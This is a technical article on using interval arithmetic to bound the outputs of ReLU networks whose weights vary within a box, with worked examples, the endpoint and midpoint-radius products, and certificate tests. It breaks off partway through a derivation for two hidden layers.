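# Interval bounds on the outputs of ReLU networks whose weights may vary

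## Networks whose weights are known only to within a range

A neural network computes its outputs from an input and a large set of stored numbers, its weights and biases. Most analyses of a trained network treat these numbers as exact, but a chip may store rounded copies, a memory fault may change one of them, and further training may shift them all. If each number is off by no more than a stated amount, interval arithmetic gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds on every output, using a few times as much computation as running the network once.

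The networks in question are feed-forward networks with ReLU activations. Such a network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, sums the products and adds its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a negative number by zero and leaves any other number alone: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For layer k,

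zₖ = Wₖ aₖ₋₁ + bₖ and aₖ = ReLU(zₖ),

where Wₖ is the layer's matrix of weights, bₖ its vector of biases, zₖ its pre-activations and aₖ its activations. The input x takes the place of a₀. The last layer usually omits the ReLU, so that outputs can be negative.

A classifier has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output. The margin is the output for the correct class minus the output for a rival class, and the prediction stays correct as long as every margin is positive. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for verifying networks with varying weights, divides the possible outputs into a safe and an unsafe set. For a network that predicts a quantity rather than a class, the safe set may be a tolerance interval around a reference value.

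### The weight box

The weight box is the set of all networks whose weights and biases each lie within a stated interval, usually the trained value plus or minus a radius ε. With ε = 0.01, a weight trained to 0.30 may take any value from 0.29 to 0.31. The radius is an l-infinity bound, which limits the change to each weight separately, so every weight may move by the full ε at the same time.

*Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses one radius for all layers and, for simplicity, treats the biases as exact. Weng, Zhao and colleagues note that the same analysis also allows a separate radius for each layer and covers biases. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives the most general version, in which every parameter has its own radius, set to zero if the parameter is exact. Wurm also distinguishes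 stored parameters from the connections that use them. In a convolutional layer, many connections use the same stored parameter, so an error in that parameter appears on all of them.

### Why weights vary

Rounding is a common reason that weights are known only to within a range. Weng and colleagues treat quantisation, which replaces high-precision weights with values from a short list, as a non-adversarial weight perturbation. The spacing of the listed values determines the radius of the interval around each weight. For example, 256 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1 lie about 0.0078 apart, so rounding a weight in that range to the nearest value changes it by at most about 0.0039.

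Hardware can also make weights uncertain. Zubair and colleagues list imperfections in analog accelerators and bit failures in digital ones, and Wurm adds radiation-induced faults, a concern in avionics and space electronics. Analog chips introduce a small error in every weight at once, which is the case a weight box describes most directly. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) reports training methods for weight noise and simulations of their use on such hardware. Unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, stays inside a box only with some probability, so any guarantee holds with that same probability.

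An attacker may also change the weights. Weng and colleagues examined the fault sneaking attack, which alters a layer's weights so that the network mislabels chosen images but most of its other predictions stay the same. On a ten-layer classifier of handwritten digits, the attack changed last-layer weights by at most 0.073, and overall accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 94.3%.

Flipping stored bits can change a single weight much more. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that uses two intervals, one for non-negative values and one for non-positive values, to enclose every value a weight can reach after a given number of flips. For example, the number 5, stored in eight-bit two's complement, can become 1, 4, 7, 13, 21, 37, 69 or −123 after one flip. A single interval would have to run from −123 to 69 and would contain mostly values that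 cannot occur.

Later training also changes the weights, and the largest change in any one weight gives the radius of a box around the old weights that contains the new ones. Training a Bayesian neural network yields a probability distribution over weights instead of a single value for each. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) draw weights from that distribution and build a box around each draw, with wider intervals for more uncertain weights.

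### Varying weights and varying inputs

Most research on guaranteed bounds for neural networks concerns exact weights and a varying input. The usual example is an image whose pixels may each change slightly. With a weight box, the input is fixed, and the question is whether the network still gives the right answer for all weights in the box. Each guarantee therefore covers one input, and a claim about accuracy on a data set requires a separate calculation for each example.

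Weights multiply activations that themselves depend on earlier weights. For example, a network with one input x = 1, one hidden neuron with weight w = 2 and an output weight v = 1 has an output of v · ReLU(wx) = 2 for the correct class. If the rival output is constant at 1, the margin is 1.

- If only the input varies, by up to ε, the smallest margin is 2(1 − ε) − 1 = 1 − 2ε. It stays positive for every ε below 0.5.
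- If w and v both vary, by up to ε, the smallest margin is (2 − ε)(1 − ε) − 1 = 1 − 3ε + ε². It stays positive for every ε below about 0.38.

The squared term comes from the product of two uncertain weights. Each further layer of uncertain weights adds a factor, which raises the degree of the output polynomial. If only one layer's weights vary, the activations entering that layer are constants, so its pre-activations depend linearly on the weights, much as in the input problem.

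Wurm proved that this difference affects how hard an exact answer is to compute. For ReLU networks with exact weights, checking that the outputs stay within given limits for all allowed inputs is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm is fast in every case. With a weight box, the corresponding problem is ∀ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial condition holds for all real numbers. Researchers generally expect such problems to be harder than co-NP-complete ones. The result holds for a fixed input, and even when the radii shrink as the network grows.

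Wurm's proof requires some parameters to appear on two connections, as in convolutional layers. The complexity remains open when every weight appears only once. This case is at least as hard as the input problem if radii may differ between weights, which can be shown by setting every input to 1 and giving the first layer one uncertain weight per input, with the same interval as the pixel it replaces. If all other weights are exact, the rest of the network receives exactly the values that a varying image would have supplied.

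The result also limits the reuse of existing tools. Many exact verifiers for the input problem express the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables. This works when the weights are constants, but when they are variables, the constraints contain products of unknowns, so they are no longer linear. Wurm concludes that, in general, no mixed-integer linear program of manageable size can replace these constraints unless two complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are equal.

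### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic computes bounds that may be wider than necessary instead of solving the exact problem. It replaces each number with an interval [a, b] and each operation with a rule for intervals.

The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]. For example, [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. Subtraction pairs opposite ends, because a difference is smallest when the first number is smallest and the second is largest: [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

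The product of [a, b] and [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of endpoints, ac, ad, bc and bd. For [−1, 2] × [3, 4], these are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8]. Four products are enough because, when one factor is fixed, the product is linear in the other, so its extremes occur at the ends of that factor's interval. This rule, called the endpoint product, gives the exact range of a weight times an activation when the two vary independently.

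The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the range of its outputs. For example, [−4, 8] becomes [0, 8]. Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses these rules to compute each neuron's lower and upper bounds from those of the previous layer.

Computer arithmetic also adds small rounding errors. A careful implementation rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so that no possible value falls outside. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) instead defines the interval operations directly on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store fractions. The resulting intervals contain every output the network can produce in floating-point arithmetic.

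### Certificates, tests and failed proofs

A bound is sound if it contains every value that can occur. A certificate is a proof that a property, such as a correct prediction, holds for every network in the weight box. If a sound method gives a positive lower bound for every margin, these bounds together certify that the prediction is correct.

The true tolerance is the largest radius at which no network in the weight box violates the property. (Strictly, it is a limit, because some margin may be exactly zero at that radius.) In the example with w and v, it is about 0.38. The certified radius is the largest radius at which a given method can certify the property, and it is never larger than the true tolerance.

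Weng and colleagues state the exact problem as finding the network in the box with the smallest margin and checking whether that margin is positive. They then replace the true outputs with bounds that are easier to compute, and search for the largest radius at which the bounds still guarantee a positive margin. The search can use repeated halving, because a larger radius only adds networks to the box. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) instead studies the smallest weight change that alters a prediction. If the size of a change is measured by the largest change to any single weight, the size of that smallest change is the true tolerance.

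Testing cannot prove safety, because infinitely many networks in the box remain unchecked even after a thousand have predicted correctly. It can refute safety by finding one network in the box with a wrong prediction, whether through random sampling or a deliberate attack.

Random draws of the weights are especially unlikely to come near the worst case in large networks. Consider a neuron with 10,000 inputs, all equal to 1, whose weights may each change by up to 0.01 in either direction. In the worst case, all the weights change by 0.01 in the same direction and the pre-activation shifts by 100. If each change is instead drawn independently and uniformly from between −0.01 and 0.01, the changes mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the shift is only about 0.58. As a rough estimate, a million random draws would produce no shift much above 3.

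An attack, which searches for bad cases, does better but can still miss them. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example from the input problem in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked an image of an eight with projected gradient descent, a standard method that improves a perturbation in small steps. After 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, the network still classified the image as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a permitted perturbation that made the network classify it as a two.

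A failed certificate does not show that any network in the box makes a mistake. Suppose that uncertain weights give a hidden neuron an activation h between 0 and 2, that the output for the correct class is h + 1 and that the rival output is h. The margin is 1 in every network in the box. Interval arithmetic bounds the two outputs separately, by [1, 3] and [0, 2], and subtraction gives [−1, 3] for the margin. The lower end is negative, so certification fails even though no network in the box makes a mistake. This happens because the calculation lets the two copies of h vary separately, when they are always equal. The bit-flip verification method therefore returns either "Proved" or "Unknown", and "Unknown" does not mean that an attack exists.

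### Origins

Rosalind Cicely Young published rules for calculating with intervals in 1931, before electronic computers existed. The modern subject dates from the late 1950s. Sunaga's *Theory of an interval algebra and its application to numerical analysis* (1958) gave the basic operations and, according to *Interval analysis theory and applications* (2000), showed how to bound a function over an interval from endpoints alone. The paper received little attention at the time. According to Hansen's *Publications Related to Early Interval Work of R. E. Moore* (2001), Ramon Moore had the idea independently in the spring of 1958 and had published a report on carrying it out by computer by January 1959. Many accounts date the field from Moore's 1966 book, *Interval Analysis*.

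Networks with interval weights appeared in verification research as a way to simplify larger networks. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020; first presented in 2019) merges groups of neurons and gives each merged connection an interval that accounts for the original weights. This interval must be the range of the original weights multiplied by the number of merged neurons on the sending side, so two merged neurons with outgoing weights of 7, 8, 10 and 11 give [14, 22]. The original weights are exact, and the merging introduces the intervals in exchange for a smaller network.

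IBP became prominent through work on the input problem. Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that networks can adapt during training so that these simple bounds become tight, and that each calculation of the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. IBP is at the core of all recent leading methods for training networks with input guarantees, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

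In 2020, two groups extended output bounds to networks with uncertain weights. Weng and colleagues wanted to protect predictions against quantisation and tampering. They derived linear bounds for changes to one layer and combined them with IBP when several layers change. Wicker and colleagues needed to check whole boxes of weights in Bayesian networks, which earlier IBP methods could not do because they assumed fixed weights. They applied the endpoint product to every weight and activation, which allows the input and all the weights to vary at the same time.

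## How interval arithmetic bounds a network layer by layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) processes the network's layers in the same order as an ordinary prediction, but replaces each weight and bias with an interval.

### The first layer

In the first layer, the weights are uncertain but the input x is exact. If a weight may change by up to ε in either direction, its product with the input value xⱼ may change by up to ε|xⱼ|. A neuron adds one such product per input value, and all its weights may take their worst values at once, so the changes add up to ε(|x₁| + |x₂| + …). The sum in brackets is the l1 norm of the input, ‖x‖₁. If each bias may also change by up to ε_b, the first-layer pre-activations lie within

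W₁x + b₁ ± (ε‖x‖₁ + ε_b).

Each neuron's interval is centred on its pre-activation in the trained network, and the interval's radius, ε‖x‖₁, is the same for every neuron in the layer. If each weight has its own radius, the radii form a matrix E, and E|x| replaces ε‖x‖₁.

For example, take the input x = (1, −2), with ε and ε_b both equal to 0.1. The l1 norm is 3, so every first-layer interval has a radius of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Suppose that the layer has two neurons:

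- Neuron A has weights 0.5 and 0.2 and bias 0.1. Its trained pre-activation is 0.2, and its interval is [−0.2, 0.6].
- Neuron B has weights 0.8 and −0.2 and bias 0.2. Its trained pre-activation is 1.4, and its interval is [1.0, 1.8].

Real inputs have many more values, so their l1 norms are larger. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with an average brightness of about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its l1 norm is therefore roughly 100, so a weight radius of 0.01 can shift each first-layer pre-activation by about 1.

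The ReLU then acts on both ends of each interval, which never makes the interval wider. Neuron A has an activation in [0, 0.6], and neuron B keeps [1.0, 1.8]. If both ends of a neuron's interval are negative, its activation is zero in every network in the weight box, so the neuron contributes nothing to the next layer.

The same step works for any activation function that never decreases. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) also covers functions that both rise and fall, by splitting them into pieces that only rise or only fall.

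### Later layers and the endpoint product

From the second layer on, both the weights and the incoming activations are uncertain, so bounding the product of a weight and its activation generally requires comparing four products of endpoints. After a ReLU, however, the activation lies in an interval [l, u] with l ≥ 0, so the product cannot fall when the weight rises. The smallest product therefore uses the lower weight endpoint, w − ε, and the largest uses the upper one, w + ε. The sign of the weight endpoint determines which end of the activation interval to use. For example, the smallest product is (w − ε)l if w − ε is positive and (w − ε)u if it is negative.

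| Weight interval | Smallest product | Largest product |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely non-negative (w − ε ≥ 0) | (w − ε)l | (w + ε)u |
| Crosses zero | (w − ε)u | (w + ε)u |
| Entirely non-positive (w + ε ≤ 0) | (w − ε)u | (w + ε)l |

Suppose a second-layer neuron receives A with weight 0.5 and B with weight −0.3, and has a bias of 0.2, each with radius 0.1. The weight interval for A is [0.4, 0.6], so the product lies in [0, 0.36]. The weight interval for B is [−0.4, −0.2], so the product lies in [−0.72, −0.2]. Adding the bias interval [0.1, 0.3] gives a pre-activation in [−0.62, 0.46], and the ReLU turns this into [0, 0.46].

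The rule also has a matrix form. For a matrix M, let M⁺ be a copy with every negative entry set to zero, and M⁻ a copy with every positive entry set to zero. Let W − ε and W + ε be the weight matrix with ε subtracted from or added to every entry. The lower and upper bounds L and U on a layer's pre-activations are then

L = (W − ε)⁺ l + (W − ε)⁻ u + b − ε_b

U = (W + ε)⁺ u + (W + ε)⁻ l + b + ε_b

where l and u are now the vectors of lower and upper bounds on the incoming activations.

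For a single layer, these bounds are as narrow as possible if the incoming activations can vary independently within their intervals. This follows from a general result in *On the Exponentiation of Interval Matrices* (2009) that the interval product of two interval matrices is the smallest interval matrix containing every product of their members. Interval evaluation of an expression gives the exact range when each variable occurs only once, as each weight and each activation does in a neuron's sum.

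The width of each product shows where the uncertainty comes from. Subtracting the ends in the table shows that, for a weight interval that does not cross zero, the width is

|w|(u − l) + ε(u + l).

The term |w|(u − l) is uncertainty from earlier layers, scaled by the weight. The term ε(u + l) is new uncertainty from the weight, which grows with the size of the activation. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen, 2026) uses a general inequality with the same two parts to bound the width of the product of any two interval matrices.

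### The full calculation and why it is sound

For a network with K layers of weights, the calculation has these steps:

1. Compute the bounds on the first-layer pre-activations: L₁ = W₁x + b₁ − (ε‖x‖₁ + ε_b) and U₁ = W₁x + b₁ + (ε‖x‖₁ + ε_b).
2. Apply the ReLU to both bounds to obtain the activation bounds l₁ = ReLU(L₁) and u₁ = ReLU(U₁).
3. For each later layer k, insert lₖ₋₁ and uₖ₋₁ into the matrix formulas to obtain Lₖ and Uₖ. Apply the ReLU to both, except in the last layer.
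4. Return L_K and U_K as the bounds on the outputs.

The proof of soundness is by induction on the layers. When any network in the weight box runs on x, its first-layer pre-activations lie between L₁ and U₁, because no weight differs from its trained value by more than ε and no bias by more than ε_b. Since the ReLU never decreases, the first-layer activations lie between l₁ and u₁.

Now suppose that the activations of layer k − 1 lie between lₖ₋₁ and uₖ₋₁. Each weight of layer k lies in its own interval, so its product with an activation lies between the smallest and largest products of their intervals' endpoints. A neuron's pre-activation is the sum of these products and the bias, so it lies between the sum of the lower bounds and the sum of the upper bounds, which are the neuron's entries in Lₖ and Uₖ. The ReLU preserves order, so the activations of layer k lie between lₖ and uₖ. By induction,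 the outputs of every network in the box lie between L_K and U_K.

In their 2020 work on Bayesian networks, Wicker and colleagues used the same layer-by-layer argument to prove this for the more general case in which the input varies too. The calculation then starts from an interval for each input value. These values may be negative, so the first layer needs the full comparison of four products.

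The induction requires only that each interval contain the true value, so any sound method can supply narrower intervals for some layers, and IBP can continue from there. If two sound methods give different intervals for the same neuron, the overlap of those intervals also contains the true value.

The same reasoning applies to convolutional layers, in which many connections use the same stored weight. Wicker and colleagues rewrite such a layer as a fully connected one. If each copy of a weight then has its own interval, the box also contains impossible networks in which the copies differ. The bounds are still sound because the box contains every network in which the copies agree.

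### The midpoint-radius product

For interval matrices whose entries may have any sign, the endpoint product is slow in practice because it must compare four products for every pair of entries, whereas numerical libraries are fastest at ordinary matrix multiplication. The midpoint-radius product avoids these comparisons. According to *MidRad to/from InfSup*, a mailing-list message about a standard for interval arithmetic, the midpoint-radius product speeds up interval matrix multiplication by orders of magnitude.

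The method describes each interval by its centre and half its width. For an activation in [l, u], the midpoint is m = (l + u)/2 and the radius is r = (u − l)/2. Write the actual weight as w + δ, where δ is at most ε in size, and the actual activation as m + ρ, where ρ is at most r in size. Their product is

(w + δ)(m + ρ) = wm + wρ + δm + δρ.

The last three terms are at most |w|r, ε|m| and εr in size. The product therefore lies within

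wm ± (|w|r + ε|m| + εr).

For a whole layer, the midpoints of the pre-activations are Wm + b, and the radii are |W|r + ε(‖m‖₁ + ‖r‖₁) + ε_b. Here |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value, and m and r are vectors.

The result is sound but may be too wide, because it adds the largest sizes of three terms that may not reach their extremes together. For non-negative activations, a short derivation gives the exact excess. Since m + r = u and m − r = l, the midpoint-radius interval for a weight w ≥ 0 is [wl − εu, wu + εu]. Its upper end, (w + ε)u, agrees with the endpoint product. Its lower end combines the trained weight with l and the change in the weight with u, as if the activation could take both values at once. The difference at the lower end depends on the size of the weight:

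- If w ≥ ε, the endpoint product has the lower end (w − ε)l, which is higher by ε(u − l).
- If w < ε, the endpoint product has the lower end (w − ε)u, which is higher by w(u − l).

For negative weights, the same differences appear at the upper end, with |w| in place of w. In every case, the excess width is

min(ε, |w|)(u − l).

In the small network above, the weight from A adds an excess of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 at the lower end, and the weight from B adds 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 at the upper end. The midpoint-radius interval for the second-layer neuron is therefore [−0.68, 0.54] instead of [−0.62, 0.46]. The ReLU then removes the excess at the lower end, leaving [0, 0.54] instead of [0, 0.46].

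Rump (1999) proved in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic* that the midpoint-radius product is at most 1.5 times as wide as the smallest interval containing all the products. The bound holds for single numbers, vectors and matrices. A ReLU network can reach this bound when w = ε and l = 0. The weight interval is then [0, 2ε], and the endpoint product is [0, 2εu], which is 2εu wide. The midpoint-radius product is [−εu, 2εu], which is 3εu wide.

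The factor cannot be larger for non-negative activations. The endpoint product is always at least 2εu wide, and by the excess formula the excess is at most ε(u − l), which is no more than half that width.

Activations with l = 0 are common because the ReLU produces one whenever a pre-activation interval crosses zero. Weights as small as the radius are usually less common, and for larger weights the excess is a smaller share of the total. For example, a weight of 0.3 with radius 0.01 and an activation in [1, 1.1] give an endpoint product of [0.29, 0.341] and a midpoint-radius product of [0.289, 0.341], which is about 2% wider. But the factor of 1.5 applies to one multiplication. In a deep network, each layer passes its wider intervals on to the next, so the total excess can grow.

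The rule that Weng and colleagues use when several layers change is the midpoint-radius product. Their upper bound for a neuron with weight row w and bias b, in the notation used here, is

w · m + |w| · r + b + ε‖r‖₁ + ε‖m‖₁,

where each dot stands for a sum of products. This is the upper end of the midpoint-radius interval for an exact bias. The lower bound should subtract both terms that contain ε, but the published formula has a plus sign before ε‖m‖₁. This must be a misprint. If the activations were exact, r would be zero and the published lower bound would equal the upper bound, even though the weights were uncertain. For later layers with exact weights, their rule drops the ε terms, which leaves the usual IBP rule for a varying input.

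### What the calculation costs

An ordinary prediction multiplies each layer's weight matrix by one vector of activations. In the first layer, the interval calculation needs the same multiplication and one extra sum, ‖x‖₁. Counting the multiplications in the formulas gives the cost of later layers:

- The midpoint-radius product needs two matrix-vector multiplications, Wm and |W|r, if all the weights in a layer share one radius. The terms with ε need only sums over the activations. Individual radii add a third multiplication by the matrix E.
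- The endpoint product needs four, one for each of the matrices (W − ε)⁺, (W − ε)⁻, (W + ε)⁺ and (W + ε)⁻. These matrices do not depend on the input, so a program can prepare them once and use them for a whole data set.

Because the activations are non-negative, the signs of the weight endpoints determine in advance whether to use l or u, so ordinary matrix multiplication can compute the endpoint product too. This removes most of the usual speed advantage of the midpoint-radius product.

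Without this simplification, faster methods give wider intervals. *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication* describes Rump's method as using four ordinary matrix products and overestimating width by a factor of at most 1.5. It proposes a method that uses nine products and lowers that factor to 1.18. For ReLU networks, the four multiplications of the endpoint product give the exact result for each layer.

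Published estimates agree with these counts. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses interval weights to follow the effects of altered training data, and estimates that each interval operation takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary one. Wicker and colleagues state that the computation IBP requires is proportional to Knm, where K is the number of hidden layers and n × m is the size of the largest weight matrix. The computation for an ordinary run grows in the same way.

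In one experiment, Wicker and colleagues used IBP to process 10,500 weight boxes in 136 seconds, or about 13 milliseconds per box. The network had 512 hidden neurons and advises pilots on avoiding collisions.

### The certificate test

If the lower bound on the correct class's output is above the upper bound on every other class's output, no classifier in the weight box can predict the wrong class. For networks that predict a quantity, if the whole output interval lies within the tolerance, so does the prediction of every network in the box.

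The classifier test can fail unnecessarily, because it bounds the two outputs separately although both depend on the same last hidden layer. A tighter test subtracts the rival's row of last-layer weights from the correct class's row before computing any interval. For hidden activations aⱼ, the margin is

(w_c1 − w_r1)a₁ + (w_c2 − w_r2)a₂ + … + b_c − b_r,

where c marks the correct class and r the rival. Each activation now appears only once. Both weights in a difference may change by ε, so the difference has radius 2ε, and the bias difference has radius 2ε_b. The endpoint product of each weight difference with its activation then gives a lower bound on the margin, which must be positive for every rival.

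The improvement is largest when both classes give a hidden neuron large weights of the same sign. Comparing the two lower bounds term by term shows that subtraction raises the bound by

min(|w_c − ε|, |w_r + ε|)(u − l)

for each hidden neuron for which w_c − ε and w_r + ε have the same sign. For the other hidden neurons, the two tests agree. In the earlier example with outputs h + 1 and h, where h lies between 0 and 2, separate bounds gave a lowest margin of −1. Subtracting the rows first gives a weight difference of zero and a margin of exactly 1, so the certificate succeeds. If both output weights may change by ε, the lower bound is 1 − 4ε, which stays positive for every ε below 0.25.

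Researchers had already used this subtraction for networks with exact weights, and Wicker and colleagues extended it to interval weights. It takes little computation because it replaces the last layer's rows with one merged row per rival class. It cannot remove overestimates from earlier layers, where there is a ReLU between the weights and the output.

Sosnin and colleagues call a method complete if it confirms a property whenever the property is true. IBP is sound, but even with the tighter test it is not complete.

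### Rounding errors in the calculation itself

The proof of soundness assumes exact arithmetic. On a computer, outward rounding (rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up) preserves the guarantee. The endpoints of the weight intervals, w − ε and w + ε, also need outward rounding because they may not be exact floating-point numbers.

Converting an interval from endpoints l and u to midpoint-radius form is safe if the new interval contains the old one. *Numerical Computations and Computer Assisted Proofs of Periodic Orbits* (2016), which multiplies interval matrices with about 5,000 rows and columns, switches to rounding up, then computes the midpoint m = (l + u)/2 and the radius r = m − l. The computed r is at least m − l, so the lower end m − r is no higher than l. The computed m is also at least (l + u)/2, so the upper end m + r is no lower than u.

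The algorithm then multiplies the midpoint matrices twice, rounding up for the upper bounds and down for the lower bounds. With two more multiplications for the radius, the general method takes four matrix products. *An a posteriori verification method for generalized real-symmetric eigenvalue problems* (2019) notes that three are enough if one of the matrices is exact, and that the approach works only if the library's matrix routines support rounding up and down.

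*Fast Interval Matrix Multiplication* (Rump, 2011) describes methods that rarely switch the rounding direction. Some rely on error estimates derived in advance for ordinary matrix products. Such methods may depend on the order in which a program adds numbers, and that order can change when many processors share the work. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) warns that the order of operations can affect whether interval results are valid and how accurate they are.

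The rounding method also determines which outputs the certificate covers. With outward rounding, the intervals contain the outputs the network would produce in exact arithmetic. The intervals in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* contain the floating-point outputs, because each step rounds to the nearest floating-point number, as the network does. Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, so this guarantee applies to a network that adds its terms in the same order as the interval calculation.

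By a rough estimate, rounding hardly matters for a weight radius of 0.01, but it matters more for the smallest radii that Weng and colleagues certified, which are between 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶. In 32-bit arithmetic, one operation has a relative rounding error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, the worst-case error is about 6 × 10⁻⁵ times the sum of the absolute values of its products. If the weights are about 0.05 in size, this equals the effect of a weight radius of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Actual rounding errors are usually much smaller because they partly cancel.

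### A worked example

A small network shows how the two products behave over several layers. The input x = 1 feeds one neuron, a, which feeds two neurons, p and q. The margin is p − q + 0.5. Every connection has a trained weight of 1, except the one from q to the margin, which has −1. Each weight may change by up to 0.1. The constant 0.5 is fixed, and there are no other biases. With the trained weights, a, p and q all equal 1, and the margin is 0.5.

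The first layer gives a in [0.9, 1.1]. All hidden pre-activations are positive, so the ReLUs leave their intervals unchanged. For p, the endpoint product multiplies [0.9, 1.1] by the weight interval [0.9, 1.1], which gives [0.81, 1.21]. The midpoint-radius product has midpoint 1 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21, which gives [0.79, 1.21]. The results for q are the same.

| Quantity | Endpoint product | Midpoint-radius product |
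|---|---|---|
| a | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.9, 1.1] |
| p and q | [0.81, 1.21] | [0.79, 1.21] |
| p times its output weight | [0.729, 1.331] | [0.669, 1.331] |
| q times its output weight | [−1.331, −0.729] | [−1.331, −0.669] |
| Margin | [−0.102, 1.102] | [−0.162, 1.162] |

The lower end of the margin is the sum of the constant and the lower ends of the two products. Endpoint products give 0.729 − 1.331 + 0.5 = −0.102, and midpoint-radius products give 0.669 − 1.331 + 0.5 = −0.162. Both are negative, so neither method certifies the prediction at this radius.

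Both methods succeed at smaller radii. For any ε below 1, the same calculation gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.5 − 6ε − 2ε³ with endpoint products and 2.5 − 2(1 + ε)³ with midpoint-radius products. These bounds reach zero at about ε = 0.083 and ε = 0.077, respectively, which are the certified radii.

The failure at ε = 0.1 comes from the method, because every network in the weight box has a margin of at least 0.06. The interval calculation combines the smallest p, which requires a = 0.9, with the largest q, which requires a = 1.1, although both neurons receive the same a.

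## When the interval bounds are exact and where they start to overestimate

The interval calculation in the worked example failed because it combined two different values of the same activation. This cannot happen with one hidden layer. The interval bounds are then exact, meaning that for a fixed input, some network in the weight box reaches each end of each output's interval. Overestimates begin where several neurons depend on the same uncertain quantity.

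### One hidden layer

Take a fixed input and a fully connected network with one hidden layer, in which every weight and bias varies independently within its interval. A short derivation shows that endpoint products give the exact range of each output:

1. Each hidden neuron can reach every value in its interval. Its pre-activation is a sum of weights times constants, plus a bias. Moving each parameter to the right end of its interval gives the lowest or the highest value, and moving gradually from one setting to the other gives every value in between.
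2. The hidden neurons can reach these values in any combination, because no two neurons share a weight or a bias. The possible pre-activations therefore fill the whole box between L₁ and U₁.
3. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the possible activations fill the whole box between l₁ and u₁.
4. Each output is a bias plus a sum of products, and each product has its own output weight and its own hidden activation. All of these can vary independently, so every product can take its smallest value in the same network. The endpoint product gives exactly these smallest values, so some network has the output L₂. The same argument applies to U₂.

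For example, if the second-layer neuron in the small network with neurons A and B is an output, with no ReLU after it, the endpoint product bounds that output by [−0.62, 0.46]. Setting the weights and biases to the endpoints used for the lower bound gives a network that reaches −0.62. Neuron A has weights 0.4 and 0.3 and bias 0, so its pre-activation is −0.2 and its activation is 0. Neuron B has weights 0.9 and −0.3 and bias 0.3, so its activation is 1.8. The output weights are 0.4 and −0.4 and the output bias is 0.1, so the output is 0 − 0.72 + 0.1 = −0.62.

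The tighter certificate test, which subtracts the rival's row of output weights first, also gives the margin's exact range, because the two weights in each difference vary independently. If the lower bound on some margin is zero or negative, some network in the weight box has that margin. For one hidden layer, the certified radius therefore equals the true tolerance, and a failed certificate comes with a counterexample. The midpoint-radius product lacks this property because its interval can be too wide even for a single product.

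Zubair and colleagues proved a related result for the first layer with uncertain weights, using a model in which one disturbance can change several parameters together. They showed that a box describes the layer's possible pre-activations exactly if no disturbance affects more than one neuron's weights and bias. For example, suppose that two weights of one neuron always rise and fall together, by up to 0.1, and that their inputs are 1 and −1. The two effects cancel, so the pre-activation does not change. Adding the effects of each disturbance before computing the interval correctly gives a radius of 0, whereas a weight box, which lets the two weights vary separately, gives a radius of 0.2.

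The exactness result also covers deep networks in which only the last two layers of weights are uncertain. All earlier activations are then constant and serve as the fixed input. Someone who retrains only these two layers can therefore compute exact output ranges for any box around their weights. If only the output layer's weights vary, simpler bounds are also exact. This agrees with an experiment by Zubair and colleagues on a network with six layers of weights. Three certification methods gave similar results for changes to the output layer but often very different results for changes to earlier layers.

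### Two hidden layers

The interval for each neuron in a second hidden layer is still exact, because the neuron computes a weighted sum of first-layer activations, just as an output does in a network with one hidden layer. However, these neurons share their inputs, so not every combination of values from their intervals can occur.

In the worked example with ε = 0.1, p can equal 0.81 only if a equals 0.9, and then q is at most 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. IBP still combines p = 0.81 with q = 1.21.

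This kind of overestimate is called lost dependence, though work on interval arithmetic usually calls it the dependency problem. It occurs because quantities with a common cause vary together, but the calculation treats them as varying separately. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, give a similar example with exact weights and varying inputs. Interval arithmetic bounds the output of their small network by [0, 5], but the output could reach 5 only if two hidden neurons took values that never occur together.

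For the worked example, algebra gives the true range. Let w_p and w_q be the weights from a to p and q, and let v_p and v_q be the sizes of the weights from p and q to the margin. All four lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the margin is

a(w_p v_p − w_q v_q) + 0.5.

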